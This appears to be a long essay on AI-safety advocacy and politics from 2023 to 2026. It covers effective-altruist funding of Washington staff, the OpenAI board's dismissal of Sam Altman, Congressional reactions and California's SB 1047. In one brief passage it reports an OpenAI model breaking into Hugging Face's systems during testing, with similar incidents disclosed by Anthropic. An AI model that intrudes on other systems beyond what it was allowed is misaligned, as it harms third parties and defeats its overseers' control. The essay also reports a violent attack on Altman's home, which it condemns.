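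Members of Congress were also still listening to warnings about AI. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* describes a June 2025 House hearing on competition with China, where Democrat Jill Tokuda asked whether a government could lose control of a superintelligence. Republican Dusty Johnson said the testimony had probably scared many of his colleagues. Yet Congress was also considering a moratorium on state AI laws, so members could be alarmed without wanting more regulation.

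### Greg Casar and the value of blunt claims

Advocates of blunt language say it gets attention. Their best example is Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* persuaded him directly, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger sympathetic to the book's argument.

In September 2026, Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar*, the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced development until a new federal agency set safety rules. Casar also wants a verifiable treaty with China. This is close to what MIRI asks for, though neither sponsor is an effective altruist.

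The timing suggests that the book alone did not lead Casar to call for a pause. In July 2026, ten months after it came out, he was focused on sharing AI's economic benefits rather than on a pause (Common Dreams' *Casar Demands Hearing After OpenAI Model Goes 'Full Cybercriminal' on Another Firm*). That month an OpenAI model broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face during testing, and Anthropic disclosed similar incidents. Casar and 18 other House Democrats then demanded that the companies' chief executives testify under oath (Common Dreams' *Progressive Caucus Chair Leads Demand for AI CEOs to Testify*). He called for a pause after that. Zvi similarly describes the book as having prepared Casar to react to later events.

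Soares has noticed a similar change. He told New York magazine's Intelligencer that he used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention, but that at one meeting in September 2026 about six members of Congress came through asking questions such as "How much time do we have?"

In WYSO's *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development* (2026), Casar cited a poll by Data for Progress, a progressive think tank, in which about 70% of Americans supported an immediate ban on superintelligence and about 25% opposed it. People often support a ban in a survey without caring much about it. The pollster David Shor ranked AI 22nd of 39 issues by importance to voters, even after a sharp rise that month. Blunt claims had won sponsors for a ban but not enough support to pass one, because Trump and the Republican congressman Brett Guthrie opposed limits on frontier development.

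### The radical flank effect

A movement's most extreme members can affect support for its moderates, which researchers call the radical flank effect. The effect is positive if the extremists make the moderates look reasonable, and negative if they discredit the whole movement. The best experiments on it concern movements other than AI safety.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people in total, one on animal rights and one on climate change. Participants read about a moderate group and a second group in the same movement. The researchers varied the second group's tactics and aims. When that group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, participants saw the moderate group as less radical and supported it more. Radical aims did not produce this effect.

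Evidence from a real protest also supports this. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations*, surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted a motorway in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, rose from about 50% to 53%. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. The study had no comparison group that missed the protests, so other events could have contributed.

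Extreme tactics can still hurt the group that uses them. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments in which participants gave less support to movements that took actions such as blocking highways or vandalising property. In five of the six, participants also supported the cause less.

Yudkowsky has radical aims, but he pursues them through books, interviews and meetings. This most closely matches the condition in which Simpson and colleagues found no benefit for moderates. The studies also measured public support, not access to officials. Participants could easily tell moderates from radicals, whereas opponents in Washington call both "doomers". If officials don't see a difference, the moderates can't gain from the contrast.

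These results give little support to confident claims on either side. Each side believes the message it already prefers is also better publicity. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* observes that gradualists think caution preserves opportunities, while MIRI thinks the public is tired of cautious language.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026, between 3 and 4 a.m., someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Officers reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* also reports that he had posted 34 messages on the public chat server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development. A blog in his name discussed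 *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, was among the industry figures who blamed inflammatory rhetoric from "doomers" (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*). PauseAI answered that it "unequivocally condemns this attack" and all violence, intimidation and harassment. Transformer suggested that the field had raised the alarm without building a broad movement that could turn fear into political action.

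Yudkowsky and Soares ask governments to use force under a treaty, which is different from asking a reader to attack someone's house. But a reader who believes that a few companies are about to kill everyone, and that governments will do nothing, may not care about the difference. At least one campaigner had been reckless. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, parted ways with John Sherman about two weeks after hiring him to lead public engagement, because clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the language. Warnings of catastrophe don't reliably lead to attacks, though. Climate activists have issued them for decades without much violence against oil executives.

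The arrest was the clearest official response to the attack. Neither Transformer nor The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that any official changed a policy or cut off contact with safety groups because of it. Advocates still appeared before Congress. That autumn Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee known for his forecasts of AI catastrophe, testified at a Senate subcommittee hearing on rogue AI agents. According to an observer quoted by Zvi, senators from both parties wanted new legislation, and one asked whether Congress should ban AI systems from improving themselves.

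## Reporting on effective-altruist funding of Washington staff, 2023 to 2024

While some advocates were calling for a pause in 2023, other people with EA funding were working inside the government on the details of AI policy. That October, Politico's Brendan Bordelon described how they got there in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). The complaints that followed came from both parties while Biden was still president, so they are more useful than most evidence for judging whether EA's reputation hurt advocates.

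### How the fellowships worked

Open Philanthropy began with a trial of 15 fellows, for which it set aside $2,869,940, according to the grant record in Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)*. That averages about $191,000 per fellow, though the money also covered training and payments to some of the host organisations. Two fellows worked in the Senate, three in federal agencies, and ten at think tanks and nonprofits such as the Brookings Institution.

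Remco Zwetsloot, who ran the trial, then set up an independent nonprofit to continue it, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. He explained the process in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023):

1. Open Philanthropy and other donors give money to Horizon.
2. Horizon picks people with technical knowledge, mostly of AI or biotechnology, and trains them part-time for about ten weeks in how policy is made.
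3. Fellows and possible hosts interview each other. Horizon says it doesn't steer anyone to a particular office.
4. Horizon pays the fellows it has matched for one or two years. In 2023 most had a base salary of $105,000, and recent graduates $70,000.
5. The host decides with the fellow what to work on. Some fellows spend a year at a think tank and then move into government.

By October 2023, the three senators Majority Leader Chuck Schumer relied on for AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Blumenthal, who was proposing AI licences, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

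Open Philanthropy also funded think tanks that advised the same people. It gave $97 million to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) between 2019 and 2021, nearly all of the centre's funding. In spring 2023 it gave more than $15 million to RAND, a much older and larger think tank, to spend at the discretion of its chief executive, Jason Matheny. Matheny had been CSET's founding director and then a technology adviser in Biden's White House. A senator might therefore hear about AI risk from a fellow in his own office, a RAND witness and a CSET paper, all partly funded by the same couple.

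### Who else pays for congressional staff

Congress has depended on outside fellows for decades because it employs few technical experts. Two months after the Horizon article, Bordelon (2023) reported in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* on six AI fellows placed by the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). A former Microsoft executive who advised OpenAI had suggested the programme and helped raise money for it. Heinrich and Rounds took fellows from this group too.

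TechCongress, another fellowship, sets out stricter rules in *About Us*. Its early money came from LinkedIn cofounder Reid Hoffman, but it now refuses corporate donations.

| Programme | Fellows | Main funders | Rules on funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon's trial year | 15 in 2022 | Open Philanthropy | Open Philanthropy says it took no active part in screening or placement |
| AAAS, AI group | 6 in 2023 | About 35% from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia; the rest from foundations, nonprofits and individuals | Companies have no say in selection or placement |
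| AAAS, main programme | More than 270 in 2023 | Government, science foundations and nonprofits | Extensive safeguards against corporate influence |
| TechCongress | 130 since 2016 | Foundations such as Knight and Ford | No corporate money; no funder above 25% of the budget |

The amounts were not unusual. The Knight Foundation's grant, announced in *TechCongress to place more technologists in Congress with a $2.25M investment*, was nearly as large as Open Philanthropy's. It was also not new for a technology billionaire to pay for government staff. In *Playing Both Sides*, Winters (2022) described how the philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had indirectly paid the salaries of White House science officials.

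"Took over Washington" was therefore an exaggeration for a programme of this size. Horizon stood out because it started with one donor, who had a strong view about the subject the fellows would advise on. TechCongress's 25% rule would have forbidden that. The companies behind the AAAS group had a more obvious interest in AI rules, but there were five of them, and they supplied only about a third of the money.

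### The criticisms and the replies

David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought that the use of Horizon suggested an attempt to mask the source of the money. That seems too strong, since the grant record lists all 15 of the first fellows and their hosts, and Politico found many of the later placements on Horizon's own website. But Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's current money came from Open Philanthropy, and outsiders still can't easily work it out. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a summary of tax filings, lists $7.5 million in 2024 from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable, both of which pass on gifts from donors they don't have to name.

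RAND had a worse problem with openness. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND scientist whom Politico called a well-known effective altruist, emailed several people a detailed plan for licensing AI. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and he asked the recipients to "keep this document and attribution off the public internet". RAND's spokesman said the draft was not final, which explains why Alstott didn't want it published, but he had already shared it with the people who might act on it.

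Common funding can make the views of a few people look like a consensus. Alstott testified to a Senate panel in September 2023 alongside CSET's director, Dewey Murdick. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". One funder supported both men's institutions, so their agreement deserved less weight than agreement between independent experts. That doesn't make them wrong or insincere. Donors tend to look for people who already share their concerns. A later section discusses how far to discount advice from people with a common funder.

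The replies are more convincing on some points than on others:

- *Screening.* Horizon and Open Philanthropy said they did not select fellows for their beliefs about long-term risk. Yet an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 said the fellowship would consider people who "share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". The same document said that it did not expect any particular worldview.
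- *Control.* Zwetsloot said Horizon turns down donors who want specific policy outcomes. A donor can still shape the debate by choosing the topic, and this one paid for experts on AI and biosecurity rather than on, say, housing. The fellows' work was fairly varied, though. One had helped run a federal programme that sent out free Covid tests, and others had worked on auditing AI tools for equity.
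- *Profit.* Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, so critics suspected that he wanted rules that would protect those companies. He promised to give any return from Anthropic to charity. One of Anthropic's founders, Jack Clark, had also publicly opposed licensing that June, which makes a joint plan to win licences for the company hard to believe.

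Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, worried instead that talk of extinction would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and privacy. RAND replied that analysts could discuss both. Within weeks, Biden's executive order addressed both, covering civil rights and consumers as well as dangerous models. The effect on Congress is harder to judge because Congress passed no major law on either.

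Some officials resented the idea that effective altruists had captured them. Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department, told VentureBeat in January 2024 that people at the department had worked on AI safety long before effective altruists "stumbled into Washington policymaking circles". By then he ran a company that sold AI testing to the government, so he had a business interest in presenting concern about AI safety as mainstream.

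### RAND and the Biden order

In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND had helped write Biden's executive order. RAND's spokesman said it had offered initial recommendations for some provisions. In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, summarised Politico as reporting that Alstott and his colleagues had supplied "substantial" written drafts, particularly for Section 4, which covers safety and includes the reporting rules for powerful models. Cruz added that the order contained all six recommendations Alstott had made to the Senate in September 2023.

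If Politico was right, people close to EA helped draft Biden's executive order on AI, the most important federal AI policy of the period, less than a year after FTX collapsed. They can't have lost much credibility with the Biden White House by then. Politico's report didn't undo the order either. In April 2024 the White House announced that agencies had finished every task due within 180 days, and the order stayed in force until Trump revoked it.

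### The House Science Committee's letter

The same month, members of Congress objected to a plan to give RAND federal research money. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was setting up the AI Safety Institute under Biden's order. On 2 November, NIST staff told the House Science Committee that the agency intended to fund two outside groups, apparently without competition. NIST then did not mention the plan at a public meeting or at a later briefing for congressional staff.

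Six members of the committee, including the Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, and the senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, wrote to NIST on 14 December, according to Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*. They complained about the lack of competition and the quality of AI safety research from outside groups, which they said often "hide behind secrecy" and "fail to provide evidence of their claims".

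The members did not name RAND as the intended recipient. Politico got the name from two anonymous people, one of whom worked on policy for a large technology company and so may have had an interest in the outcome. The letter's footnotes do list a RAND report on AI and biological weapons as an example of work without academic peer review.

NIST answered that it was exploring a competitive process and that "no determinations have been made". If the committee's account of the November briefing is right, this answer was a retreat, although NIST did not say it had ruled out RAND.

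The letter is probably the best evidence in this episode for the credibility view. Members of both parties signed it, it was not a pretext for opposing a president of the other party, and the same committee had invited Matheny to testify in June (House Science Committee, 2023). Politico's two sources also said that members and staff were worried about RAND's ties to Open Philanthropy. But the lawmakers' written objections were to secrecy, weak evidence and a grant without competition, which could have applied to any group. They asked NIST to follow its usual standards and did not ask it to abandon AI safety.

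### Paul Christiano's appointment

Paul Christiano is an AI researcher with long-standing ties to EA. In March 2024, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that NIST employees were threatening to resign over plans to give him a senior post at the AI Safety Institute. They reportedly feared that his links to EA and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was said to have chosen him herself, and one source called the hiring rushed.

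The story rested on two anonymous sources, and VentureBeat did not say whether they worked at NIST or name anyone who had resigned. A later Ars Technica report, quoted in Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*, referred to the staff opposition as "rumors". Some of the unease is still plausible. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists called Christiano "extremely qualified" for the weapons-risk work Biden had ordered, but understood why measurement scientists would be apprehensive about testing for hypothetical dangers.

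Raimondo still appointed Christiano, naming him Head of AI Safety on 16 April, according to *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion* (Phib, 2024). Christiano had run a team at OpenAI that pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. He had also started a project to test advanced models independently. Raimondo could defend the choice on that record without discussing EA.

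### Britain

Politico's October article also claimed that researchers affiliated with EA "largely dominate" Britain's efforts to regulate advanced AI. It offered much less support for this than for its claims about Washington, with no list of British officials, salaries or grants. Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park a few weeks later, which shows that catastrophic risk was prominent there but not who had put it on the agenda. The British connection later became an issue in the United States. In *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024), the senator asked the Justice Department to investigate whether the UK-based Centre for the Governance of AI should have registered as a foreign agent. The centre's activities had included lobbying federal officials and helping to host a conference in San Francisco.

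### Cruz's inquiries

Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, used the funding stories more than any other senator in these episodes. On 1 July 2024 he wrote to the Commerce Department, one of four agencies he questioned about staff paid by outside sources. His letter, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), cites Politico's October 2023 investigation and a New York Post story about Moskovitz's fellows, so the link between the press and an official is unusually clear.

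The law at issue was the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets nonprofits and universities lend staff to federal agencies and keep paying them. Agencies don't have to report these loans to the government's central personnel office. Cruz had a fair point about transparency, though TechCongress lists him among the members of Congress who have hosted its outside-funded fellows.

Effective altruism was a small part of Cruz's case. He called Moskovitz a leader of the movement, but concluded that "large AI technology companies" were shaping policy from the inside. He objected to Christiano because Christiano had worked at OpenAI. In September, when he demanded that RAND explain its part in the Biden order, he mainly accused the administration of wanting to censor conservatives, and he mentioned effective altruism only to describe a former OpenAI board member. He also called Open Philanthropy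 "the charitable arm of these AI companies", which it was not. Cruz already thought the order was invasive and bad for competition, so the reporting seems to have given him names and examples to use against it.

As a member of the minority, he could ask for documents but not force anyone to hand them over. Some documents became public later. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) drew on records of how Matheny, while in the White House, had brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET to work on AI. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, but the federal government reimbursed it every month, so taxpayers paid it rather than Moskovitz. Buchanan said that he had followed the ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He also said that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

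Horizon kept operating throughout. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favourable review by an adviser to donors, reports that it has placed more than 50 fellows and that everyone who finished the programme stayed in policy or public service. A Rutgers University careers page has since advertised places for people who can start by August 2027.

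## The OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman, November 2023

On 17 November 2023, about a month after Politico's first article on EA in Washington, OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Two of the four directors who removed him had close ties to EA. Staff and investors revolted, and within five days the company had agreed to take him back. Critics concluded that effective altruists had nearly destroyed a successful company over a speculative fear.

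### Five days

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, and in 2023 the nonprofit's board still controlled the business. The board's task was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity. Its six members were Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and the outside directors Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

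On Friday 17 November, OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman was leaving because he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The announcement gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took over as interim chief executive. The board also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay at the company. He resigned the same day, and three more people, including the director of research, left soon afterwards, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

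Investors and executives spent the weekend trying to get Altman back. On Sunday the board instead chose Emmett Shear, a cofounder of the streaming site Twitch, to replace Murati.

On Monday Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, said it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research team. About 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned. The signers claimed that Microsoft had promised them all jobs, according to the think tank CEPA. Sutskever signed the letter too, three days after helping to remove Altman. The employees had money at stake, because the dismissal endangered a planned share sale that valued the company at $86 billion.

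On Tuesday OpenAI said Altman would return. TechCentral's *This is the new OpenAI board* (2023) lists the new board's members as former Salesforce co-chief executive Bret Taylor, former Treasury secretary Larry Summers, and D'Angelo. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats.

### The directors' ties to EA

Early reports gave different counts of the directors connected with EA. Fortune (2023) counted "at least two". Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023) said that three of the six had "deep ties" to the movement, and VentureBeat later wrote that all the outside directors had EA connections.

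| Director | Connections to EA |
|---|---|
| Helen Toner | Had worked at Open Philanthropy and other EA-linked groups; a director at CSET, which Open Philanthropy funded; adviser to the Centre for the Governance of AI |
| Tasha McCauley | On the board of Effective Ventures, which ran the Centre for Effective Altruism; MacAskill had named her among the movement's "senior figures"; adviser to the same governance centre |
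| Adam D'Angelo | Had worked with Dustin Moskovitz at Facebook; on the board of Moskovitz's software company |
| Ilya Sutskever | None reported, though Semafor considered his views on AI sympathetic to EA |

Toner had also led a local EA group in Melbourne, according to DailyAI's *Harry Potter and the Effective Altruists running OpenAI*.

The evidence linking D'Angelo to effective altruism (EA) is much weaker. According to Asana's *Adam D'Angelo*, he joined the board of Moskovitz's company in December 2008, which was years before Moskovitz became the main funder of AI safety. He had never explicitly identified with EA, according to a passage from the blog Astral Codex Ten copied in Astral Codex Ten Scene Wiki's *Tasha McCauley*. He had signed a 2023 statement that AI could cause human extinction, but so had Altman. All three outside directors therefore had EA connections only if knowing an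 EA donor counts as one. By that standard, the new board had an EA connection too, and Summers had even said that he believed in effective altruism.

OpenAI, by contrast, had understated its board's ties to effective altruism. In September 2023 it told a journalist that none of its directors were effective altruists, which is hard to reconcile with McCauley's position at Effective Ventures.

EA's funders did help shape the board. The $30 million grant described by Open Philanthropy (2017) began a partnership that put Holden Karnofsky on OpenAI's board. He left in 2021, around the time Toner joined. In *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, the technology writer Loeber infers that Karnofsky chose her as his successor. A reader replied that the partnership had lasted only three years, so Karnofsky could have recommended her but not installed her.

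Toner and McCauley could not have removed Altman by themselves. A majority of the six-member board was four, so if Altman and Brockman were opposed, all the other directors had to agree.

### Why they did it

In the early account, believers in EA fired Altman because they thought he was developing AI recklessly. According to later testimony, Sutskever played the leading part. In October 2025 he testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which accused Altman and others of betraying the company's nonprofit mission. According to the partial transcript, *Videotaped Deposition of Ilya Sutskever*, he had considered removing Altman for at least a year but thought it impossible while most of the board was friendly to Altman. Three directors left between January and July 2023, and nobody replaced them.

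The outside directors then asked Sutskever for evidence. He thought the request had most likely come from D'Angelo, the outside director with the weakest link to EA. Sutskever sent them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying, undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. At the trial in May 2026, she testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

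Sutskever wasn't an ally of the two EA directors either, and had little contact with them in 2023. At one point he supported removing Toner from the board, after she published an article that October criticising OpenAI and, as he remembered it, praising Anthropic. The main complaints came from two senior executives with no reported ties to the movement, which is probably the best evidence against an EA plot.

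The complaints were not necessarily fair. Sutskever admitted that he had not checked Murati's stories with the other people involved, because "it didn't occur to me". He called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. He had reasons to go easy on Altman, since he still owned a stake in OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his legal fees, but his interests were mixed because he had also founded a new AI company.

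The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal for the new board and finished in March 2024. It found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". This doesn't show that the old board was wrong, since a board may have good reason to dismiss someone it isn't obliged to dismiss. OpenAI's summary of the review attributed the decision to a breakdown of trust, not to worries about product safety or the pace of development. That contradicts the early account, although OpenAI published no full report that outsiders could check.

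Toner gave her reasons publicly in May 2024, saying that Altman had withheld information from the board, including about the release of ChatGPT and his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund, and had misinformed it about the company's few formal safety processes. Two executives had also reported "psychological abuse". At the trial she described a "pattern of behavior" with no single cause, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2026).

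Safety was part of the dispute, even if no particular disagreement about it led to the dismissal. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported McCauley's testimony that directors doubted whether they could really oversee the business just as the stakes for AI safety were rising. In testimony quoted by Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown*, Sutskever called Altman's conduct "not conducive to safe AGI". A director who expects AI to become dangerous has more reason to insist on an honest chief executive, so EA ideas may have made Toner and McCauley more willing to act. None of the testimony shows whether they would have voted differently without those ideas.

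The two concerns overlapped in one section of the memo, which accused Altman of misleading Murati about whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, had to go through an internal safety review. But Sutskever later conceded that he had not known whether Altman supported or opposed the review.

The claim that the directors were willing to destroy OpenAI has more support. After the dismissal, executives warned them that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying, in effect, that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. This was a defensible reading of the nonprofit's purpose, and Sutskever himself could imagine extreme circumstances in which it would be true, though he was sure these did not apply. But Toner was responding to a warning made after the vote, so her reply is poor evidence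 of why she voted as she did.

Sutskever also described brief talks that weekend about merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge. He opposed the idea and remembered Toner as the most supportive director, but did not know whether she or Anthropic had made the first approach. OpenAI's lawyer asked him about Toner's connection to Anthropic through Open Philanthropy and Karnofsky, whose wife, Daniela Amodei, was at Anthropic. These connections are real and explain why the talks looked suspicious, but they don't show that anyone planned a merger before Altman's dismissal.

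Both sides in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI had reasons to present the dismissal selectively. Musk's lawyers used testimony from the former directors and executives to attack Altman's honesty, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). OpenAI's lawyers asked about the directors' inexperience and connections, and the company subpoenaed nonprofits during the litigation. Altman denied fostering a "toxic culture of lying", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The judge adopted the jury's advisory verdict for OpenAI and dismissed Musk's claims, KTVU's *Live updates* reported. The verdict concerned Musk's claims about the nonprofit's mission, so it did not settle whether the board had been right about Altman.

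### Investors and technology executives

The affair damaged EA most clearly within the technology industry. Earlier that November, Microsoft's president had argued that OpenAI's nonprofit status made it more trustworthy than Meta. Vinod Khosla, an early investor, had told a conference the week before the dismissal that people "get hung up on structure". OpenAI's structure then allowed four directors to dismiss the chief executive without warning investors, some of whom considered writing their stakes down to zero. Paul Graham, a cofounder of the startup investor Y Combinator, called the directors "misbehaving children".

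Investors could object to Altman's dismissal without having any view on AI risk. They had put billions into a company whose directors did not have to protect their money, and the directors had failed to explain a drastic decision. EA was easy to blame because it was already notorious for its ties to FTX.

In an essay written the day after the dismissal, Loeber pointed out that some of the people and institutions behind it also wanted to shape AI policy. He doubted that they could govern superintelligence if they couldn't govern a handful of talented people, and he suggested that AI might need less governance rather than more. The essay contains almost all of the credibility view.

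The argument is a fair criticism of the board's competence, and Sutskever's testimony about a rushed process supports it, but it is a weaker argument against regulation. The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they could not stop Microsoft from hiring him or the staff from following him. A regulator backed by law would not depend on the company's employees in the same way.

EA also lost its most direct influence over a leading AI company, because neither director who had worked closely with the movement stayed on the board.

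### Lawmakers and the opposite lesson

Altman's dismissal came during negotiations over the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. France, Germany and Italy wanted companies that make foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, to regulate themselves. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators, told Reuters that the crisis showed "we cannot rely on voluntary agreements brokered by visionary leaders". He wanted enforceable rules for the most powerful models (Fortune, 2023). Silicon UK's *Sam Altman Ouster Adds Fuel To EU AI Regulation Debate* describes renewed calls from other lawmakers for binding rules.

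CEPA thought the crisis might defeat the three governments' plan, because negotiators could point out that OpenAI's own board shared their fears. That December, negotiators agreed on a law with binding duties for general-purpose models. Parliament had wanted such duties before Altman's dismissal, so the affair probably didn't change Benifei's opinion, though it gave him a good example. France's digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, responded to the dismissal by inviting Altman and his team to France, but he was courting a business leader rather than commenting on EA.

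American officials' known actions mostly concerned the companies, and neither of two reported inquiries was directed at safety advocates. By December, the Federal Trade Commission was reportedly examining Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI, and by February 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission was reportedly investigating whether Altman's communications had misled investors.

The affair also did not stop the Biden administration's work on AI safety. Biden's executive order, signed 18 days earlier, stayed in force, and Raimondo appointed Paul Christiano the following April. Members of Congress may have thought less of EA in private. The House Science Committee sent its letter to NIST within a month of the crisis, but the planned RAND grant is enough to explain it. As with FTX, testimony from a lawmaker or aide whose mind the affair had changed would be better evidence than the letter's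 timing.

Some people close to EA came to agree with Benifei. Jaan Tallinn, who had put millions into EA-linked nonprofits and AI startups, told Semafor that the crisis showed the "fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes". He had already supported government action on AI, so the crisis mainly weakened his confidence in companies' internal governance.

Toner and McCauley similarly warned in The Economist in May 2024 against relying on AI companies to govern themselves, citing Altman's return to the board and the departure of senior safety staff. OpenAI's new board replied that it agreed AI needed effective regulation (Kachwala, 2024, *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members*).

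## The fight over California's SB 1047, 2024

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024 to turn some of AI companies' voluntary promises into law. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it on 29 September. A group with EA funding had helped draft the bill, and some opponents used that against it. Because the fight took place before Trump returned to office, it shows how officials with no part in the later change in policy reacted to such attacks.

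### What the bill required

SB 1047 applied only to very large models. The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered a new version of such a model if fine-tuning it (training it further) took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost the developer more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the computing thresholds but not the dollar amounts, which would rise only with inflation.

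SB 1047 was meant to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. They also included harm on that scale caused by a model acting with little human supervision, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime. Developers were not responsible for harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

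A developer's duties came in three stages:

1. Before training, it had to secure the model against theft, build a way to shut it down, and write a safety protocol with tests and conditions for a shutdown. It had to publish a redacted copy.
2. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, keep records that would let others repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. It could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm.
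3. Afterwards, it had to send the state Attorney General a yearly statement of compliance, report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year.

In a full shutdown, a developer had to stop training the model and stop running every copy it controlled. The developer did not have to be able to stop copies that other people had downloaded.

The Attorney General could sue for damages, court orders and penalties. The main penalty was up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or up to 30% for a repeat violation. For the cheapest covered model, those caps were about $10 million and $30 million. The penalty applied only if the violation had caused injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent risk to public safety. Unlike the licensing schemes proposed in 2023, the bill did not require developers to get the state's permission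 to train or release a model.

### The August amendments

Wiener weakened the bill shortly before the final votes. Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes the June version, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) quoted several of the disputed clauses in a letter of 2 August. The final text differs from these in six main ways:

- *Perjury.* Company officers no longer had to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, though the bill still prohibited misleading statements about safety protocols.
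- *Standard.* Developers had to take "reasonable care", a familiar idea in negligence law, where they had previously had to provide "reasonable assurance" of safety.
- *Regulator.* A planned Frontier Model Division disappeared. A nine-member board would approve regulations, and companies would report to the Attorney General.
- *Fine-tuning.* The $10 million minimum was new.
- *Shutdown.* The duty now clearly applied only to models that the developer controlled.
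- *Audits.* These would start in 2026 and not 2028, but a developer no longer needed an auditor's certificate before release.

Anthropic had asked for changes and cautiously supported the result. Brookings (2024) attributed the last amendments partly to misreadings of the bill. That may be true of some of them, but the June definition of a shutdown did include covered models without specifying who had to control them.

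### The sponsors

In California, a bill's sponsors are the outside groups that help draft and promote it. Senator Scott Wiener's office named the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice as the sponsors of SB 1047.

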